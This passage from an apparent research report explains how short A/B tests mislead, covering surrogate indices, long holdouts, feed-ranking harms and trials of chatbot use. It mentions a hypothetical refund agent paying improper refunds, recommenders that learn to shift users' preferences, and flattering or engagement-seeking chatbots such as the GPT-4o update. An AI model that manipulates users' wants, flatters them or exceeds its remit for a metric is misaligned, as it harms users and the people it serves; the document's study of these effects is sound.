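It then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the group with the new version minus the average index in the control group.

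The shop could do this with two first-month measures, top ratings and repeat orders. Suppose its records show that a customer who gives a top rating brings in $20 more profit over the year, and that each repeat order is associated with another $10. In a one-month test, the refund agent raises the share of customers giving top ratings by 10 percentage points and the average number of repeat orders by 0.05. The predicted effect on yearly profit is 0.10 × $20 + 0.05 × $10, or $2.50 per customer.

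Besides random assignment, the prediction depends on two strong assumptions. *Surrogacy* requires that the agent affect the year's profit only through the early measures, and that no hidden factor drive both the measures and the profit. This assumption fails if the agent starts paying improper refunds in month two, and if those refunds average $4 per customer, the true effect is a loss of $1.50. *Comparability* requires the early measures to mean the same thing in the experiment as in the records. Customers in the records gave top ratings for good service, but some in the experiment give them because they received money they were not owed, and such a rating may be worth much less than $20.

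In the *surrogate paradox*, a change improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a product can raise short-term engagement while more people leave in the long run. One cause is an unmeasured factor such as free time. People with more free time use a product more in the first week and are also more likely to stay, so the data overstate how much each extra hour of use helps keep them.

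Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the results after an early cutoff date, built the index using data from three other places, and compared its prediction with the simple effect up to that date.

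| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Prediction from the index | True nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the actual long-term effect, even though the comparability assumption failed a direct statistical test. The simple measure was almost double the actual effect because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, so it also needs time to become accurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Most of the precision therefore comes from that assumption, which a company cannot check until the long-term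 outcomes arrive.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, predictions from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months did no better than existing practice.

The training programme in Riverside ended for each participant, but a new version of a product stays in place. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the usual index predicts the lasting effect of a short treatment and misses the effect of continuing it. If each month with an AI assistant lowered a clerk's score on a skills test by one point, an index built from a one-month trial might correctly predict a lasting loss of one point, but after a year of use the clerk would have lost 12. Huang and colleagues' method carries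 the prediction forward period by period. In two experiments on WeChat, each with more than a million users, its error was on average about 60% lower than that of two simpler forecasts. It still assumes that the early measures capture everything that will matter later.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it tends to detect movements in the long-term measure. Clicks respond within hours, while people take months to decide whether to leave. When the proxy and the long-term measure disagree, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) gives each a weight. The proxy gets more weight the more closely its past effects tracked effects on the long-term measure. A company can learn that weight only from past experiments that measured both.

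### How often short tests get the direction wrong

The advertising company Perion saw a clear reversal in its results when it tested display adverts on its search homepage. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues, 2019) reports the cumulative revenue per user at each date, with about 98,000 users in each group.

| | 14 days | 28 days | 60 days | 90 days |
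|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the adverts | $0.278 | $0.397 | $0.483 | $0.538 |
| Without them | $0.272 | $0.394 | $0.488 | $0.549 |
| Difference | +2.2% | +0.8% | −1.0% | −2.0% |

Perion declared the adverts a success after two weeks and began building them into the site. It discovered the reversal only because it had left the original groups in place. The running total understates the change. Between day 14 and day 90, users with the adverts brought in $0.260 each, 6% less than the others. Schamroth and colleagues give no margin of error for the 90-day result. In 91% of 123 Perion experiments, the decision made at 14 days was still right at 60 days. Basing the decision on a forecast from the trend raised that to 97%.

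Reversals like Perion's are rare, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. Their paper, published in August, draws on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants had seen short-term and long-term effects point the same way. The exceptions cluster in three areas:

- changes to the signals that rank content by quality, as in a Facebook holdout whose users were more active after a month and less active after two years;
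- "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away;
- pricing, particularly where customers book far in advance.

Effects also change in size without changing direction. Participants said that on social media, an effect on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. In an experiment on Pandora, the music service, the effects of more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

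Sigerson and colleagues' most quoted statistic comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared the surrogate index's predictions after 14 days with results measured after 63 days, for 1,098 new versions in 200 tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and the index never favoured a version that was significantly harmful. But judged by the 63-day results, it identified only 65% of the versions worth launching, and 21% of the versions it favoured showed no significant benefit.

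High agreement is easy to achieve when few versions are worth launching. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new versions are. An index with Netflix's accuracy would find 65 of them and wrongly favour another 17, so its results would match the later decision in about 95% of cases, but rejecting every version would match it in 90%. Two months is also short for a slow failure, and all the tests concerned personalised recommendations.

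Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge reasons for caution in concluding that reversals are rare. Long experiments are expensive, so platforms reserve them for their most important changes, and teams usually end tests with very large effects early. The evidence therefore comes from an unrepresentative set of experiments. Most of the outcomes are also business ones, such as the number of daily users, and a product could harm people for years without reducing how often they open it.

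Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail there. Their alternative treats each past experiment as one data point. To predict a new product's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, they find past experiments with similar early effects and use their later effects. This method does not require surrogacy, but the company must already have completed many long experiments, and the new product has to resemble some of the old ones.

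Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". They recommend running at least a few, because a company cannot otherwise tell whether its surrogates work. They also warn that a surrogate can become unreliable when a team targets it directly. For example, if people who returned after seven days used to stay for months, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would return after seven days, but returning would no longer predict that they would stay.

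### Holdouts for AI models and agents

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem when developers change the model or its instructions, rather than a ranking algorithm. Published experiments on AI products rarely keep a comparison group for long. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how a widely used coding assistant moved from three models to one. Each experiment drew a new random sample of users, and the developers did not directly compare the final version with the original three-model system. Keeping one group on the original system throughout could have revealed any small losses that built up across tests.

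Developers replace models so often that it is unclear what a long-term holdout group should be compared with. If a company updates its model every six weeks, a 12-month holdout compares one old model with a sequence of eight or nine new ones. The result measures the combined effect of the updates on users, but it doesn't show which update caused it.

At each update, the company could instead keep a random 1% of users on the previous version for six months. Four or five such groups would exist at a time. Groups held back at consecutive updates differ by just one update, so a difference in their outcomes would suggest that update was the cause. But to detect a rise in departures from 10% to 10.5%, each group would need about 59,000 people, so the company would need nearly six million users. It would also have to keep several old models running and fix any security faults in them.

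Holding back a feature is easier than holding back a model, because both groups can receive every new model while only one gets a feature such as memory of past conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) used this design for five days. Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One random group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of all past sessions, and a third's received only the participant's answers to an initial questionnaire. The third group let the researchers separate the effects of knowing personal facts from the effects of a growing memory. At most 100 minutes of conversation per participant is far too little to reveal a slow failure, but the same random assignment could run for a year.

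Shared memory reduces the number of independent observations in an experiment. The shop's single agent serves 180,000 customers from one set of notes. If those notes go wrong, all the customers are affected, and the comparison with the holdout shows only what happened to that one agent. To find out whether memory generally causes improper refunds, the shop would need many agents with separate notes, and the *n* in the formula would count agents, not customers. With ten agents that have a memory and ten that do not, it could reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.3 times the standard deviation between agents.

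A one-day group like Google's could be useful when the person changes rather than the system. In the clinic, half the clerks could use the AI to draft letters every day. The rest would write their own, except on one randomly chosen day every few months, when they would check the AI's drafts. Staff would plant errors in some drafts and remove any that the clerks missed before the letters went out. Both groups would be checking the same AI's work, so if the daily users caught fewer errors than the one-day users on the same day, the difference would come from months of habit.

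A clinic can withhold its own software from a control group, but it can't easily stop them from using similar chatbots on their phones. If half the control group uses a similar tool by the end of the year, the measured effect halves, and the groups have to be four times as large to detect it as reliably. Employers can ask people what they use, though some may not admit it.

Withholding a product can also be wrong. Holding customers back from the refund agent does them little harm, but holding users back from better safeguards in long conversations would leave people in crisis with a version the company knows to be weaker. Companies could give every safety fix to everyone and hold back only optional features. A randomised start is easier to justify when a company can't serve everyone at once, because some people have to wait anyway.

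The company also needs a rule, set in advance, for ending the experiment if one group is clearly being harmed. If it checks the results every week for a year and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, it has about a one in three chance of a false alarm when the versions are identical. Each weekly check therefore needs a stricter threshold.

The ethical objection assumes that the company already knows the new version is better. Perion thought it knew this after two weeks, but the users it had left without adverts turned out to be worth more to the company. If nobody has measured an AI feature's effects over a year, people in the holdout may be better off without it.

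AI developers have another reason to run some long experiments. A surrogate index learned from one kind of change may fail for another, and a company that changes its models, tools and memory within months has few completed experiments that resemble the next one. It could start by withholding memory from a random 1% of its users for a year, then check its two-week measures against that one long-term result.

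## Recommender systems and the harms that short engagement tests missed

Social media companies have run some long experiments of this kind on *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which posts or videos each person sees. A few gave the opposite result from the short test. These systems are simpler than a refund agent, but billions of people have used them for more than a decade, so researchers have had far longer to look for slow harms.

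### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the recommender predicts how likely that person is to click on each available post, comment on it, share it or keep watching it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Real formulas often have hundreds of extra terms. Some are *quality terms*, which lower a post's score for every viewer if it looks like spam or clickbait.

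The weights matter a great deal. In this invented example, a comment counts ten times as much as a click.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score | Score without the comment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a town budget | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Insult aimed at the other party | 8% | 5% | 0.58 | 0.08 |

In 2021 Facebook made a change like the one in the last column when it removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Its staff had found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones that surveyed users called bad for the world.

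Smitha Milli and colleagues found a similar gap on Twitter. The platform's algorithm promoted angry posts about political opponents, but people who rated the posts in their own timelines were less interested in seeing more of the political ones.

Ranking by engagement also gives people things they come back for. Twitter kept a random group of users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. This comparison doesn't show how much of their extra use people with ranked feeds would endorse afterwards.

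### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from how much the guest ate. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely guess that the guest wanted more.

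Their model treats each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. The reflective one, whose judgment the model treats as the user's real interest, decides whether to open the app, but can leave only when the impulsive one lets go. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item also costs *W*, the value of doing something else. The expected results of a session are

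- items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
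| Content that is hard to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Content that is even harder to put down | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A one-week test that counts items would show a gain of about 40% for both the second and third feeds, though one helps the user and the other removes almost all of the original benefit. If the platform can only raise *p*, viewing peaks when the feed has no value to the user, because raising *p* further makes the user quit.

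The platform in this model aims to make its users happy and goes wrong only by assuming that their behavior shows what they want. The model also assumes that users know in advance how hard it is to stop scrolling the feed. If real people take months to find out, a short test will record their longer sessions but miss the users who later leave.

### Experiments that changed sign

Most effects keep their direction over time, as platform staff told Sigerson and colleagues, but the exceptions include several changes to quality.

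| Change for a random group | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms | Posts viewed rose about 0.4% after one month | Less activity than other users after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only a few, relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Use was higher after a year |
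| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | People worked harder at refining their searches | People came back less often |

In Facebook's quality experiment, most of the early gain came from switching off the ranking terms that push down clickbait and *ad farms*, pages that exist mainly to show adverts. A team that judged the change by a month of activity would have concluded that these terms reduced engagement. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the loss after two years, so it is unclear whether it was larger than the early gain.

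Facebook's data scientists ran the notification experiment for a year because they suspected that people who were more satisfied would eventually use the app more. They report in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that use among people who received fewer notifications crept back up "little by little" and finally overtook that of the group that received more. A company that ended the test at the usual two weeks would have kept sending the extra notifications.

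All four later results still measure activity, so they don't show that anybody was better off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the long experiments measured the number of items more accurately, but not the net benefit.

Platforms have sometimes tried to measure benefit directly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the changes and a holdout group that went six months without them. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes cut reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect well-being.

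According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. By the sample-size formula for holdouts, a company needs 6,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and 160,000 to detect one of 0.01. Narrow questions work better. One platform reported that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that raising teenagers' general well-being was quite difficult.

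Safety and engagement can also conflict throughout a test. Economists led by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People whose extension hid the posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, but they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts, so a company that judged the change by engagement would have rejected it.

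### Six experiments around the 2020 election

The largest attempt to measure political harm was a collaboration between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. All the participants were volunteers. Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) summarises most of the results.

| Change for a random group | Length | Effect on use or on the feed | Effect on polarization |
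|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in chronological order | Three months | Time spent fell 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Three months | Less political news and less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Three months | Their share of the feed was 36%, against 54% in the control group | None detected |
| No posts from sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods | Three months | Exposure to these sources fell about 70% | None detected |
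| No political adverts | Six weeks | Adverts removed | None detected |
| Account deactivated | Six weeks | No use of the platform | A small fall, not statistically significant |

Each experiment also measured other attitudes, such as trust in the media or belief in false claims, and nearly all of those results were null too. The first row comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), and the fifth from *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

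*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested 23,377 people and could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight attitudes. This is strong evidence against a large, quick effect but weak evidence against a slow one. If the ordinary feed raised hostility towards the other party by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total after three months would be 0.03, far too small for the experiment to rule out. If the effect continued at the same rate for ten years, it would reach 1.2, a very large change.

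### What the control group was seeing

The results of a feed experiment depend on which feed the control group sees. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes overlapped with the experiments, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. In a separate dataset from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the same period.

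Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This correction is rough because, as Bagchi and colleagues warn, the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and their dates do not match exactly.

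The emergency changes also affect the newest null result. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by untrustworthy sources from feeds that Meta was already cleaning. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates, in a commentary republished by the University of Technology Sydney, that Facebook users in the experiment lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so the experiment did not test sources they had missed.

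Meta could not block publication of the studies, and the academics had the final say over the text. But Meta helped choose the questions and owned the measuring instruments. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

### Switching off and switching on

Most of these experiments took something away from people who had already used the platform for years. That design can miss lasting harm, because researchers can't clear a person's memory or habits the way they can remove what an agent has learned by clearing its notes.

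In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the share who prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Among those who had been on the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

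The follow lists suggest a reason. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was off, so the chronological feed still showed them the activists' posts. These follows are accumulated state, like the refund agent's notes, so an experiment that only removes the algorithm will underestimate its effect.

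One weakness of this explanation is that people had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so those who started on the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for some other reason. The effects were also fairly quick, appearing within seven weeks. They concerned current issues, and the researchers found no effect on party identification, which may take much longer to change.

Political feelings can sometimes change measurably during a short experiment. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to move posts hostile to democracy or to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people on X. This changed how participants felt about the other party within ten days. The method did not need the platform's cooperation, and it targeted the content that researchers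 suspect of causing hostility, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some for the better and some for the worse.

### Trials of quitting

A trial in which people leave a platform measures the effect of everything on it. In an early American trial, leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day and brought small improvements in happiness, anxiety and depression. Newport reports in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* that participants planned to use Facebook much less after the trial. Counting clicks does not capture this kind of later judgment.

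The 2020 deactivation study was about 20 times larger. It paid some people to stay off a platform for six weeks and compared them with people who left for one week. Prithvi Iyer reports that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not statistically significant overall after correction for the number of tests, though the estimate for women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111. A French trial, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, pooled its result with earlier ones and estimated the gain at 0.05.

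In the 2020 study, people who left also knew less about recent news, although they became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones.

Court filings made public in November 2025 describe another such trial, called Project Mercury, which Meta ran in 2020. US school districts suing the company allege that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then stopped the research. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People who know they have left Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, which is a weakness in every trial of this kind. But the filings show why outsiders cannot assume that published experiments are representative of all the experiments companies have run.

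### Harms to everyone at once

Every experiment so far assigned individual users to different feeds. Someone given a chronological feed still interacted with friends, journalists and politicians whose own feeds had not changed. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer, who had worked on such problems at Facebook for more than four years, and Schroeder (2023) argue that these experiments miss what may be the largest effect, which is that ranking by engagement rewards publishers and politicians for divisive posts and so leads them to write more.

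Suppose a newspaper has a million readers on a platform, and the platform tests a new ranking formula on 1% of them. Angry headlines now reach more of those 10,000 readers, but nothing changes for the rest, so the editor has no reason to write differently. After the launch, angry headlines reach more readers across the whole platform, and the editor starts writing angrier ones. The test could not have predicted this, because the editor's incentive appeared only after the launch. Comparing users with a holdout group kept on the old formula would also miss the change because of interference, since the holdout group reads the same newspaper.

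To measure the effect, a platform would have to randomise whole communities, such as towns or countries, and keep them apart for years. The closest historical example is Facebook's spread across American colleges, but the order in which colleges got access was not randomised.

### Systems that change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If a feed can change those preferences, a system rewarded for clicks can also get more of them by making users' preferences easier to satisfy.

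Suppose someone clicks on 30% of the local news stories she sees, and always will. At first she clicks on only 20% of conspiracy videos, but each one she sees raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 60%. Over ten posts, local news gets three clicks and the videos get about 2.5. Over 100 posts, the news gets 30 clicks and the videos get about 52. A system that maximizes clicks over ten posts will therefore show her the news, while one that maximizes clicks over 100 posts will show her the videos until she wants them. The longer horizon makes the outcome worse here because the system is still maximizing clicks.

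David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike analysed this incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In small simulations, they found that a system trained only on its immediate reward can still learn to change its environment if an outer process keeps whichever copies score best over a longer period. A company creates such a process when it runs several versions for months and keeps the one with the most clicks, even if nobody intends the result and no version plans for it. One remedy they tested was to rotate systems between groups of users, so that no system benefits from the changes it has caused.

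In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users. Penalising shifts beyond an acceptable range reduced this behaviour, though someone has to decide what is acceptable. People's tastes also change without a recommender, and some changes are welcome, such as learning to like jazz.

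In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how the environment or the users could change. The simulations therefore show that the incentive has an effect when people are that easy to change, but they do not show that real people are. The follow lists on X are some evidence that feeds alter later choices, but they do not show that the algorithm promoted activists because doing so would make users more active later.

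### The case that the harms are small

Researchers have looked for political harm in some of the largest field experiments in social science and have mostly found none. The material that people worry about is also rare. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources supplied about 1% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites similar findings, along with 2016 survey data that showed no clear link between Facebook use and false political beliefs.

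The gains from quitting an app or feed are real but small, and people who quit one often spent some of the freed time on others. If no feasible experiment can detect a harm to whole communities, critics cannot show that it exists. Television, economic change and politicians could all explain rising hostility.

This case is strong for the average American adult over periods of up to three months, but weaker for particular groups. About 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no effect on the heaviest consumers either, but that estimate was less precise.

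A small average effect can also harm many people. If 10% of users have symptoms of depression above some threshold, and a platform raises everyone's symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 10.9%. Among the 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month in 2020, that would be roughly two million more people. The calculation assumes that symptoms follow a bell curve and that the effect lasts, and the trials have established neither.

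Much of the evidence also describes feeds that no longer exist. Most of the 2020 experiments changed a feed built around friends, groups and pages that people had chosen to follow. In November 2025 James Boasberg, the federal judge who ruled for Meta in an antitrust case, found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. The null results therefore may not apply to feeds of recommended video. Meta also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the experiment on untrustworthy sources can no longer be repeated there, as Rizoiu notes.

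People could protect themselves by changing their settings, but few do. According to a 2021 Meta document made public in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, and 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

### How far the comparison with chatbots and agents goes

Chatbot developers can make the host's mistake too, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. A chatbot that ends every answer with a tempting offer to continue would raise the probability *p* in the model, and a one-week test would record longer conversations. If the chatbot also remembers its users or learns from them, it has the same opportunity to change what they want.

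The comparison with feeds is weaker when people use AI for work. A feed has no task to complete, so platforms have little but engagement to measure. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug can run the program and see whether it works. Longer use can be a sign of failure, since someone who sends 20 messages about one bug may be getting poor answers. Agents differ from feeds even more, because people use them to spend less time on a job. A company that rated its refund agent higher for longer conversations would be rewarding nearly the opposite of what it wanted.

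The person harmed can also be someone other than the user. In the model of chips and salad, the impulsive and reflective decision-makers are parts of the same person, so researchers can later ask that person which choice was right. The refund agent's customers would endorse their refunds whenever they were asked, so surveying them would not reveal the loss to the shop's owner.

Researchers studying feeds have an obvious baseline, a chronological list of posts, which they can build without deciding what a good feed is. Chatbots have no equivalent because every version has a manner of speaking its developer chose. A trial can compare one chatbot with another or with no chatbot, but not with a neutral one. But a chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer can correct a fault directly, while a platform has to change the incentives of the millions of people who write posts.

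Developers could still borrow one of the platforms' better tools, the survey about a single item. They could ask a random sample of users, a month after a conversation, whether they are glad they had it, and compare the answers with the ratings users gave that day. Few people would reply, and platforms usually deal with this by training a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform in the workshop reported that such predictions typically correlate at only about 0.2 with the real answers, so a developer that trained on them would mostly be training on something other than users' real answers.

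## Randomised trials of AI use over weeks and months

Asking people a month later whether they are glad they had a conversation shows how they judge it, but not whether they would have been less lonely without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign who uses a chatbot, which kind they use, or who gives it up. Such trials have mostly measured loneliness, emotional dependence and skill, and none of those below had people use or avoid a system for more than four weeks.

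### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI and published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

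The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. At first, people who spoke with the AI by voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent.

The best-remembered result is that heavy users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The trial didn't assign how long people used it, so this is only a correlation. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not settle whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer. A year-long survey of more than 2,000 people, covered by 404 Media and PsyPost, suggests that the link runs both ways. People who felt more isolated reported more social use of chatbots four months later,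 and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated later.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that any change in loneliness over the month could therefore reflect a trend in the whole population. The trial can show whether voice is better than text, but it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely.

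### Chatbots that befriend or flatter

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model. The coldest was formal, and the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. The researchers made the versions by adding different amounts of a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern, to the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

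In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. A company that chose between versions after one conversation would therefore overrate the warmer ones. Yet people with a warmer version were six points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects over that period. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations mostly made no difference either.

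The evidence that attachment grows with time is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week on average, but that rise came from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. About 25% would have done so by chance if each trend had been equally likely to rise or fall. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. It implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters.

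*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed a personal matter every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

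In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. An A/B test of what users liked would have favoured the version that made them find their friends less satisfying, much as OpenAI's test favoured the flattering GPT-4o. The effect on whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early in the three weeks and persisted, so a short trial that asked about this might have detected that effect.

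*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) seems to contradict the findings above. In its seven-day experiment, people who had just talked to a chatbot were less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis excluded everyone who missed a day, so it left out anyone who quit because the chatbot bored or upset them. According to 404 Media, a trial with new college students tested talking to a chatbot and texting with a randomly chosen person, and only the texting had a significant effect.

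### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can pay long-standing AI users to stop, although this doesn't make them equivalent to people who have never used AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

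Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Its members met more people in person than the others did and worked about as many hours. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. The researchers found no significant change in mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

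Drop-out is one reason for caution. In the one-day group, 26% left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, possibly because the two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71. This could have biased the result if the extra people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed. With equal drop-out, they would have made up about 13.5% of the one-day group's final sample, so they would have to differ from those who stayed by 0.1 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.7 standard deviations, to explain the whole effect of 0.1. That is unlikely, but a difference of 0.25 would explain a third of it. Dora Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for drop-out.

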